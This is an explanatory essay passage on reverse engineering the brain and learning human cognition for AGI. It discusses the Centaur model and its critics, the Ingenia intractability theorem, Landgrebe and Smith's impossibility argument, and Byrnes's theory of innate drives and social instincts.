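Alan Turing gave an older and more sweeping reason for pessimism in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). Responding to the objection that people cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do, he argued that such rules might exist even if no one could find them by observation. He had written a small computer program that took one number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next, and thought that even a thousand years might not be enough.

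Later writers turned this into an argument about neuroscience, now called Turing's wager. A brain is far more complicated than a small program, so inferring a detailed mathematical model of a brain should take even longer.

As Turing's example shows, one can easily write a program whose outputs reveal almost nothing about its rule, and modern encryption depends on this. But his challenge lets the investigator see only the outputs. Anyone who could read the computer's memory would find the instructions there. Neuroscientists can look inside a brain, at least in animals, and can interfere with it while it works. The wager therefore has little bearing on their chances, though it is relevant to attempts to learn human cognition from behaviour alone. There is also no reason to think that neural signals evolved to be hard to read. In Koene's view, the brain has extensive ways of making its signals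 reliable, such as having groups of neurons carry the same message. Reliable signals may still be hard to interpret, but they are easier to study than a cipher.

Full access doesn't guarantee success either. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, represent a circuit as a network of nodes, each of which computes a function at every time step. An intervention changes one node's function at one step. They consider the circuit reverse engineered when an investigator has produced a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that would bring it about. The limit on length prevents the investigator from storing a simulation of the whole circuit and trying every possible change.

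Gurushankar and Grover prove that, under certain assumptions, no general procedure can do this for every circuit, even with a complete description of what each node computes. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This does not rule out a method that works for brains, which is all neuroscientists need and which could use features specific to brains. Gurushankar and Grover also solve several toy cases, including a small network inspired by the brain's reward system.

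### Can a mind be taken apart?

Some critics accept that investigators can look inside a brain but doubt that they can divide it into parts. Reverse engineering usually assumes what the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability, meaning that interactions are strong within each component but weak between components, so investigators can study each one more or less on its own. Over short periods, each component behaves almost independently of the others, and over longer periods it depends only on their aggregate behavior.

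Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues against the assumption that each brain function can be matched to its own anatomical part. He describes the usual procedure as choosing an ability, dividing it into simpler functions, identifying anatomical parts, matching functions to parts, and building a model from the matched pairs. Researchers on projects such as Blue Brain, a large simulation effort, hoped that the cortex would consist of repeated columns that all compute the same kind of basic function. According to Schierwagen, nobody has found a circuit that computes such a function, and some species lack columns. A function may also be spread over many areas, and an area may serve several functions.

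Schierwagen then argues that the parts of an evolved system evolved together and interact strongly and nonlinearly, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. He adds that many different internal organisations could produce the same observed activity. Finally, he draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that computable models cannot fully capture truly complex systems and that such systems lose their essential nature when taken apart. Schierwagen counts the brain among these systems and concludes that reverse engineering "must necessarily fail".

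The evidence about columns is a problem for projects that depended on them, but the general argument against reverse engineering the brain has weaker premises. Transistors are nonlinear too, yet engineers easily divide a chip into adders and registers. Reverse engineering also does not require each function to have its own location, since a model can spread a function over many units as a brain does.

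Observation alone cannot distinguish circuits that are organised differently but produce the same activity. Silencing a particular cell will often make these circuits behave differently. Such interventions can therefore rule out many candidate circuits, though they may not narrow them to one.

Rosen's premise is harder to test this way, since he held that separating the parts destroys what makes the whole work. But experimenters can now activate or silence neurons in an intact, living animal instead of dissecting it. If models assembled from parts were bound to fail, Shiu's fly model should not have predicted feeding and grooming as well as it did. Those behaviours are far simpler than human thought, so the model's success doesn't refute Rosen, but it does suggest that "necessarily" is much too strong. Schierwagen also offers little independent evidence that brains belong in Rosen's class.

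Words such as "memory" and "attention" come from psychology, and the brain may not be organized into the same categories. Researchers who use these words to decide which parts of the brain to look for may spend years on the wrong ones.

### A circuit model that predicted something new

Researchers at Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook have had some success in the other direction, building up from known biology. MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery* describes their model, which Anand Pathak created at Dartmouth. Its basic pieces are circuits of a few neurons each. In one, excitatory neurons respond to visual input and drive inhibitory neurons, which silence the competing excitatory neurons so that only the strongest response remains.

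Pathak combined these circuits into four larger structures. The cortex processes the image, and the striatum, deeper in the brain, helps select actions and learn from their results. The other two are a brainstem and a group of neurons that adds variability by releasing bursts of the chemical acetylcholine. Early in learning, this variability makes the model try different responses. As the model improves, the cortex and striatum strengthen connections that suppress the variability, and the responses become more consistent.

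The task was to look at patterns of dots and sort them into two categories. Macaque monkeys had done the same task years earlier while researchers recorded from their brains. The team did not fit the model to any of those recordings, and compared it with them only after it had run. The model's success rate rose at about the same pace as the monkeys', with similar ups and downs. As the model learned, its cortex and striatum also became more synchronised in the beta band, a range of brain rhythms. Antzoulatos and Miller (2014) had found that beta synchrony grew between these two regions, but not within either, in monkeys learning new categories.

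The most interesting result was unexpected. The activity of about 20% of the model's neurons predicted the wrong answer and tended to precede mistakes. Earl Miller of MIT, whose laboratory had recorded the monkeys, told Hodžić in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset* that these neurons grew stronger as the model learned, although one would expect them to fade. The team first took them for a quirk of the model, then went back to the old recordings and found the same signal. Miller suggests that such "incongruent" neurons keep alternatives available in case the rules change, though nobody has yet established their function.

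Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Many learning systems improve unevenly on a two-choice task, so a similar learning curve is weak evidence for a particular mechanism. The match in rhythms is harder to judge. Miller says the waves emerged without anyone designing them in, but according to MIT News the team revised the model until it obeyed known constraints, including how rhythms synchronise neurons. The incongruent neurons are the best evidence, because the team could not have adjusted the model to produce something nobody had noticed. Several of the researchers have founded a company to sell applications of such models, so independent replication would be especially welcome.

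Testing a model on one simple task can show that a set of known biological mechanisms is enough to learn that task, roughly as monkeys do. It can't show that the same circuit would learn a language or plan a journey, or that adding more regions would eventually make it able to. The team is now adding regions and chemical signals so that the model can handle a wider range of tasks. For AGI, the important test is whether the original circuits keep working as the tasks become more varied, or whether the model has to be changed for each new task.

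### Several algorithms for the same recordings

Even a model that matches the data closely may have the wrong algorithm. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate, averaged over many trials, rises steadily from a to b while an animal makes a decision lasting a time T. The neuron might be adding up evidence, so that on every trial its rate at time t is

r(t) = a + (b − a) × t/T

Or the rate might jump from a to b at a random moment in each trial. If every moment is equally likely, the jump has happened by time t in a fraction t/T of the trials. The average rate is then a + (b − a) × t/T, which is the same line.

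These are different algorithms, but an experimenter cannot tell them apart from averages alone. Single trials can help, because halfway through a trial the first neuron fires at a rate midway between a and b, whereas the second fires at either a or b. Noise in real spikes makes this difference hard to see, but an experimenter could also change the evidence late in the trial and see how the neuron responds.

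The same difficulty affects whole models. *On the Role of Cortex-Basal Ganglia Interactions for Category Learning* presents an earlier model that reproduced behaviour and brain activity from a related macaque experiment by Antzoulatos and Miller. In that model, the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, reduce their inhibition of a loop between the cortex and the thalamus, and the cortex thereby learns which categories to form. The Dartmouth-MIT model gives a larger role to competition between neurons and to acetylcholine. The two accounts might describe different aspects of one circuit, or one of them might be wrong. Checking whether the older model also contains incongruent neurons would be an easy first step towards finding out.

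Fitting a model's parameters to recordings makes the problem worse, because a flexible model can match the data even if its computations differ from the brain's. Researchers usually guard against this by fitting the model to part of the data and predicting the rest. This catches a model that has memorised its data, but two different algorithms can both pass if the held-out data come from the same narrow task. Testing their predictions on new tasks, or under deliberate interference with the brain, is a better way to tell them apart.

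An engineer who only wants a capable machine may not care whether its algorithm matches the brain's, as long as it works. The match matters much more if the machine is meant to judge unfamiliar situations as a person would. Two algorithms can produce the same output on every recorded task and still differ on new ones, where there are no recordings to check them against.

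## Learning human cognition from behaviour, and arguments that it is impossible

Engineers could try to build a machine that thinks like a person by training it on records of what people do. They would not need to understand neurons, because the training process would search for a program that fits the records. Finding the right program may be hard, since a program's outputs can reveal almost nothing about its rule, as Turing's small program showed. But human behaviour is probably much easier to decipher than that program's outputs, and psychologists have been recording it for over a century.

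### Ten million choices

The most ambitious attempt so far is probably Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text, so Centaur did not learn about people from scratch. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had rewritten by hand as plain text. The collection contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each document follows one participant through a whole session, with the instructions, each choice and what happened next. Many of the experiments are "bandit" tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns which pays best.

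This extra training left Llama's own weights alone and added a small correction to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input X by a table of weights W, the corrected output is

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two narrow tables and α sets the strength of the correction. A W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million entries. At the width Binz and colleagues chose, L₁ and L₂ would have 128,000 between them. In total, the new weights came to 0.15% of Llama's. Only errors in predicting human choices counted during training, which took about five days on a single chip.

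Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur reads everything the participant has seen and done so far and gives a probability to each option. The score is the average negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log pₜ

where T is the number of choices and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual choice at step t. Lower scores are better. The comparisons were with plain Llama and with models that psychologists had written for particular tasks.

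| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means it typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. In the cover-story test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships in Centaur's training data.

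Some of these wins are less impressive than they look. With three slot machines, the psychologists' model did only slightly better than guessing (which would score 1.10), because its settings came from a task with two machines. The logic questions came from a law school admission test, and if they kept that test's usual five options, a score of 1.65 is about as good as guessing. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, also point out that psychologists normally fit their models to each individual, whereas Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everybody. Still, Centaur beat Llama on every test, so it clearly learned something about how people choose from the choices it was trained on.

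Centaur also predicted some kinds of data that it wasn't trained on. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is harder to predict, and measures of Centaur's uncertainty helped explain 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the psychologists' models. Centaur's internal activity was also better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing one of the decision tasks. For scans of people reading sentences, the improvement was tiny and not statistically significant at any single layer.

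### Prediction without human processes

Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the work, called Centaur "pretty impressive" in The New York Times' *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* (2025). Most published critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but question whether it does so through anything like human thinking.

Namazova and colleagues distinguish between predicting a person's next choice and producing human-like behaviour unaided. Suppose that one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and that the two swap after 50 rounds. A model that expects people to repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, but if it plays by itself, it will tend to stick with the first machine long after the swap. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Plain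 Llama, which was worse at predicting choices, switched more convincingly. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do, often because it kept using a rule that no longer applied.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. In a task that gives people either one or six free choices, Centaur scored about as well as people did (54.1 against 52.8). Namazova and colleagues found that, in the same task, Centaur did not explore more when it had more choices left, unlike people. Both findings can be right, because a player can reach a typical score with an untypical strategy. The strategy is better evidence about mental processes than the score, and psychologists designed the task to reveal it.

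Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to understand the task, using the four tasks on which it had done best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". When they deleted everything except the letters of the earlier choices, Centaur still beat those models on two tasks. An earlier paper by Xie and Zhu, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had found a similar result after removing only the crucial parts of the instructions.

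Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions. The "J" test is weak evidence for this. Centaur could still read the participant's earlier choices, many of which broke the new rule, and a good forecaster would expect that participant to keep breaking it. Centaur also did best with the original text, so it does use the context. The more damaging result is that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models without knowing what the task was. If habits such as repeating or alternating answers are enough to do that, beating those models is poor evidence of having captured human cognition. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that four tasks do not refute the whole programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

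A model of human cognition should also fail where people fail. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of a human mind and behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that, in their tests, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a person's. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if it were in the data. They also note that nobody has given human participants the text versions of the experiments, so the people and the model did not do quite the same tasks.

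Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. They gave other language models a description of one decision task, without training them on it, and some matched people's choices about as closely as Centaur had. Some of these models also matched the brain scans well, and the scans had been the most direct evidence that Centaur had become more like a brain. If models with no training on people's choices match the scans about as well, the match probably has more to do with the structure of the task than with human thinking.

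### How Centaur's developers see it

Marcel Binz, who led the work, has conceded part of this. He told The New York Times that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, from his institute, Helmholtz Munich, is less cautious and presents Centaur as combining explanation with prediction. Live Science asked the original authors about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication.

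The Centaur paper gives an example of how a model without a theory might help someone find one. Participants chose between two products after seeing four experts' verdicts on each. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the favourable verdicts and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer favourable verdicts because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then blended the two rules into a model that people can interpret and that predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

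*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends this approach. AI agents ran fifty experiments with Centaur in place of human participants, then checked the resulting theories against ten experiments on real people. According to the paper's subtitle, such theories "can generalize to humans". That would make Centaur useful to psychologists even if nothing inside it resembles a mind. In the terms used earlier, Centaur is a simulation. It is a rather narrow one, because it covers choices that fit into text, includes little about social life or language, and was trained mostly on data from people in rich Western countries.

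### The Ingenia theorem

More data might fix Centaur's flaws, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation s with what a person did in it.

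Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning. Let D be the distribution that produces the examples, B the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ the set of behaviours that would be appropriate in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, with a description at most K symbols long, such that

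Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 2 of 10 possible behaviours are appropriate, guessing works 20% of the time. The margin ε(n) has to be non-negligible, which means that for some fixed power d it is at least 1/nᵈ once n is large. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, a margin of one in a million would be enough. Her method may also fail on most attempts, provided that its chance of success, δ(n), is non-negligible too.

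This is a very low bar for human-like behaviour, so a proof that nobody can reach it would be remarkable. "Intractable" means that no method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, whereas one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a size limit k and examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold, and the solver has to say which. Either some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program that short does better than a coin toss by more than a tiny amount, which shrinks extremely fast as n grows. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara showed that problems of this kind are NP-hard, so a fast method for solving them would also give a fast method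 for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia did have a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and its y as the only appropriate behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, so guessing succeeds half the time.
2. Set K to k and run the method, repeating it enough times to make up for its failures.
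3. Test the programs it returns on fresh examples.

If a perfect short program exists, at least one of the returned programs should do better than a coin toss by ε(n), and if none exists, no returned program can do noticeably better. Telling the two cases apart takes roughly 1/ε² fresh examples, which is manageable because ε is non-negligible. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if no fast method exists for Perfect-vs-Chance, none exists for AI-by-Learning.

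### Whose behaviour is it?

Guerzhoy's main objection is that D changes meaning during the argument. D produces human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method that learns from human behaviour need not work on the examples in step 1, which might have nothing to do with people.

He illustrates this with image recognition. Machines learned years ago to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. But if the proof were sound, one could replace human behaviour in it with ImageNet's labelled photographs and prove that no machine can learn to recognise them. One could make the same substitution with a task as trivial as telling bright images from dark ones.

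The difference is that chess games and photographs have structure. Chess players make legal moves, and photographs contain edges and objects. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no learner is likely to recover the pattern, and the proof has to allow for such functions. The paper and van Rooij emphasise that D is restricted to distributions that a computer can sample quickly. This is the closest thing to a defence that Guerzhoy discusses, and he replies that the restriction still admits countless distributions unlike anything people do.

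People can carry out complicated algorithms, including ones that are hard to learn from their results, but this does little to repair the proof. People's working memory is small, so they do most such work on paper, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has a much easier job. If the records leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning becomes impossible for a reason that has little to do with cognition.

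Any repair would also have to deal with what Guerzhoy calls inductive biases, built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others. No learner does well on every possible problem, but one with suitable biases can do well on a particular kind, as children seem to. If human cognition is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume for their argument, then children learn appropriate behaviour tractably, with help from whatever evolution built in. Evolution may have needed an enormous search to find those biases, and the theorem does not show whether engineers could find them faster.

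The theorem therefore shows only that, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, no single fast method can take examples from every distribution that can be sampled quickly and find a program that does noticeably better than chance, even when a short perfect program exists. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known the gist of this since the 1980s. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and no existing AI system could prove it either, because intractability concerns how the work grows as n increases without limit. But Centaur and ordinary chatbots do much better than chance on situations of the size that people actually meet.

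Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys". They worry that people who mistake such systems for minds will form a distorted and impoverished idea of their own minds. The theorem cannot support the first claim, but the worry does not depend on the theorem. Olivia Guest, who co-wrote the paper, told The New York Times that prediction is "a red herring" because Centaur's developers used no theory of cognition to build it. The experiments on Centaur give her some support. A psychologist who trusted its average score in the slot-machine task could easily form a false idea of how people explore.

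### Brains and the limits of mathematics

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued more sweepingly in a 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They restated the case this October in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They are materialists and do not appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics.

They start from the premise that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a living organism in its natural and social surroundings. They use "complex" for systems that evolve, constantly exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed set of possible states. They hold that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. Computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They add that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole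 system, as we see when drugs or illness disrupt only part of it. They conclude that no program can reproduce such behaviour.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over time for one individual equals the average across many individuals. Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show that these averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round and eventually has almost nothing left.

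Machine learning normally assumes that a system will face situations from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so low error in training does not guarantee low error in future. They are right that there is no guarantee, but that does not make success impossible. People have no guarantee of success either when they move to a new country or start a new job.

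Non-ergodicity alone also doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it exactly and advise a player to stop. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems. They may be right, but then some further irregularity must make human behaviour unlearnable, and they assert this more than they demonstrate it.

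### Two replies from theory

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith uses the universal approximation theorems of the late 1980s. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε above zero, some neural network g satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and that training might never find it. They add that it applies to a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas people face an open-ended world and may not embody any stable function. The first of these points is enough to defeat the reply, because a network that nobody can find is no use to an engineer.

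Another reply uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It states that a universal computer, which Deutsch took to be a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer should be able to simulate one. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation needs the right equations and starting conditions, while nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain. They also argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment.

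The point about measurement is a good objection to treating the principle as a plan, but it is less convincing as a proof that brain emulation must fail, because an emulation might not need to track particles. Shiu's fly model leaves out nearly all of a neuron's physics and still predicts some of what flies do. The final objection uses the wrong standard, since a person also follows a single course of events and cannot predict an open environment. An emulated brain with working senses would only have to respond to the world about as well as the original did.

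Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with an open world without first modelling all of it. Their case against AGI therefore depends on whether engineers must understand how the brain does this before they can build something else that does. They think a trained network is just another mathematical model, confined to the patterns in its training data, and predict that tests with genuinely new material will reveal this limit. Such tests are a fair way to settle the matter, and GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 already counts somewhat against their prediction.

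### Copying people and building capable machines

Even if someone proved that nobody can copy human cognition, a machine might still be able to do the same work differently. Da Pelo and colleagues give the example of the aeroplane, which flies without working like a bird. They mean it as a warning against using AI to explain the mind, but it is also a reason not to treat Centaur's failures as limits on AI. A machine might be an excellent engineer even if it never explores slot machines as people do.

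Landgrebe and Smith's evidence from drugs and illness is open to a similar reply. Damage that ruins a person's judgment shows only what that brain needed. Many individual transistors in the 6502 were essential to running Donkey Kong, but the game also runs on machines that have no such transistors. If intelligence can also run on different hardware, even a perfect account of what brains require would not establish what intelligence requires in general.

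The Ingenia theorem concerns learning from examples of what people do, but developers no longer rely only on such examples. Reinforcement learning can lead a system to solutions that no person has written. The system's success depends on whether the scores used to train it measure the right thing and whether training can find good solutions, rather than on how closely it resembles a person. Such a system could become very capable and still be a poor guide to what a person would do in the same situation.

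## The brain's learning systems and innate drives as a design for AGI

An engineer building a brain-like AGI would copy the rules that turn a newborn's brain into an adult's, then let the machine learn on its own. A brain scan would instead copy what one adult has already learned, and Centaur was trained on the choices of thousands of adults.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, describes three ingredients of such a design. The architecture determines how the parts connect, the learning rule adjusts them after errors, and the training signals determine what counts as an error. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, so he expects neuroscience to help most with those signals.

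### What fits in a genome

A newborn's brain grows under the direction of its genome, which limits how much detail its starting rules can contain. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁹ bits

That is about 775 megabytes. Now suppose that the genome had to list the target of every synapse. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, because 2³⁶ is roughly 69 billion. For 170 trillion synapses, the list would need

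1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 36 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about a million times what the genome holds. A cleverer list would be shorter, since most neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. But even if every neuron had only 100,000 possible targets, each entry would take 17 bits and the list would still be nearly half a million times too long. It would also leave out how strong each connection is.

Genes must therefore specify rules for growing and adjusting connections, rather than the individual connections. The brain still need not start out blank, because a short rule can produce a large and precise structure. The rules could also be very hard to find, because 6.2 billion bits is enough to hold complicated ones, even after allowing for the genes' role in building the rest of the body.

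The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and made it central to his 2019 paper *A Critique of Pure Learning*. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. On his account, evolution has compressed what animals need into wiring rules, and the resulting structure lets them learn the rest very quickly. The mismatch is consistent with this account, but it is also consistent with a brain that begins with almost no knowledge, because "connect roughly at random in this region, then learn" is a short rule too.

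### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, thinks that parts of the brain start out nearly empty and others come ready-made. He set out this theory in an online series in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* summarises the changes.

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. He claims that it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs start out useless to the animal and become useful only through experience. Its large-scale architecture and learning rules are innate, but its knowledge isn't. An artificial neural network that starts with random weights learns from scratch in the same sense.

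The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains circuits that evolution has tailored to each species. Some directly trigger behaviour, such as making a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead. A mouse that had to learn about hawks from experience would probably be killed before it learned. The Steering Subsystem also has its own simple senses, separate from those of the cortex. It needs them because the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will learn to recognise hawks, so it can't wire an escape reflex to those neurons.

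The rest of the Steering Subsystem's work is training the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of how the world behaves, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and favours those it expects to bring reward. The Steering Subsystem supplies the rewards through circuits that Byrnes calls innate drives. A squirrel and a person have similar learning machinery, but a squirrel's drives reward burying nuts, while a person's reward company and status.

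The Steering Subsystem also sends more specific teaching signals, directs attention, and raises or lowers the speed of learning. It receives predictions from circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular steering signal, such as the one for fear or for crying, from what the cortex is currently representing. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

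In this theory, every human motive, including the love of justice, ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that uses model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever. This is a fair point about that kind of algorithm, but it applies to people only if the brain is the same kind of learner.

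### How a drive could attach to a friend

A drive for friendship is much harder to explain than a drive for food. Everything a girl called Anna knows about her classmate Tom is a pattern of activity in her cortex, and nothing marks that pattern as "Tom" or "friend". The Steering Subsystem has no concept of either, so it isn't obvious how thinking about Tom could trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and sketches a solution in the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

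It starts with a crude face detector in the brainstem, which responds to simple arrangements of blobs and movement. When Tom walks in, the detector turns on a signal that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). Anna's eyes and attention also turn to Tom, so her cortex represents him instead of whatever she was daydreaming about.

A Thought Assessor then learns to predict the signal. In the simplest textbook version of such a learner (Byrnes doesn't commit to a formula), the prediction p is a weighted sum of cortical activities,

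p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and each time the true signal s arrives, every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that Tom's pattern is a single input with x = 1, that its weight starts at 0, that s = 1 whenever his face is in view, and that η = 0.2. After one meeting p is 0.2, after two it is 0.36, and after ten it is about 0.89. If someone now mentions Tom, the same pattern becomes active and the prediction is strong, although there is no face to see. The Steering Subsystem can respond to a strong prediction much as it would to the detector itself, so an innate reaction to faces now reaches the learned idea of a particular boy.

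But the rule would weaken the link again whenever Anna thought about Tom in his absence, because s would then be 0. Byrnes therefore proposes that the learning rate falls to zero or close to it when the cortex is remembering or imagining things rather than attending to what the eyes see.

Anna must also register how Tom feels. Another Thought Assessor has learned from experience which cortical patterns accompany her own pleasure and distress. Seeing Tom cry activates some of those patterns. Byrnes suggests that at that moment the conspecific signal briefly cuts off attention to her own body, so the Steering Subsystem can treat the Assessor's prediction as information about Tom. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and is closer to a mental association than to deliberately imagining oneself in Tom's place.

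Finally, the Steering Subsystem has a setting that runs from enemy to friend. If Tom shares his lunch when Anna is hungry, good things start to go with the thought of Tom, and the setting for him shifts towards friend. We can condense the rest of the proposal into a rough formula:

reward ≈ a × f × d

Here a is Anna's arousal, which reflects how much the encounter matters to her; f is the friend-or-enemy setting; and d is Tom's apparent pleasure (positive) or distress (negative). With a = 0.5, f = 0.8 and d = −1, the reward is −0.4, so Tom's distress is unpleasant for Anna, and she learns to want him to be well. This can happen without any circuit in her Steering Subsystem that contains the idea of friendship.

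In the online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention, but he describes the circuit for compassion as "much more new and speculative". Nobody has found the neurons that carry the conspecific signal, though he guesses they are in the hypothalamus. One way to look for them would be to find the face detector, trace where its outputs go, and study each destination.

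Beren Millidge, who also works on brains and AI, thinks empathy may not need a special circuit. In a 2023 essay he argued that it follows from the way brains learn to predict reward, and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. In his view, "Tom is hurt" resembles "I am hurt", so some of the bad feeling carries over. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations aren't all that similar, and that people easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Byrnes's theory also implies that the bad feeling would fade as the brain learned that other people's injuries don't cause it pain, unless an innate drive kept renewing the feeling. If Millidge is right, a brain-like AGI might acquire some empathy without anyone designing it in.

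### Many cost functions

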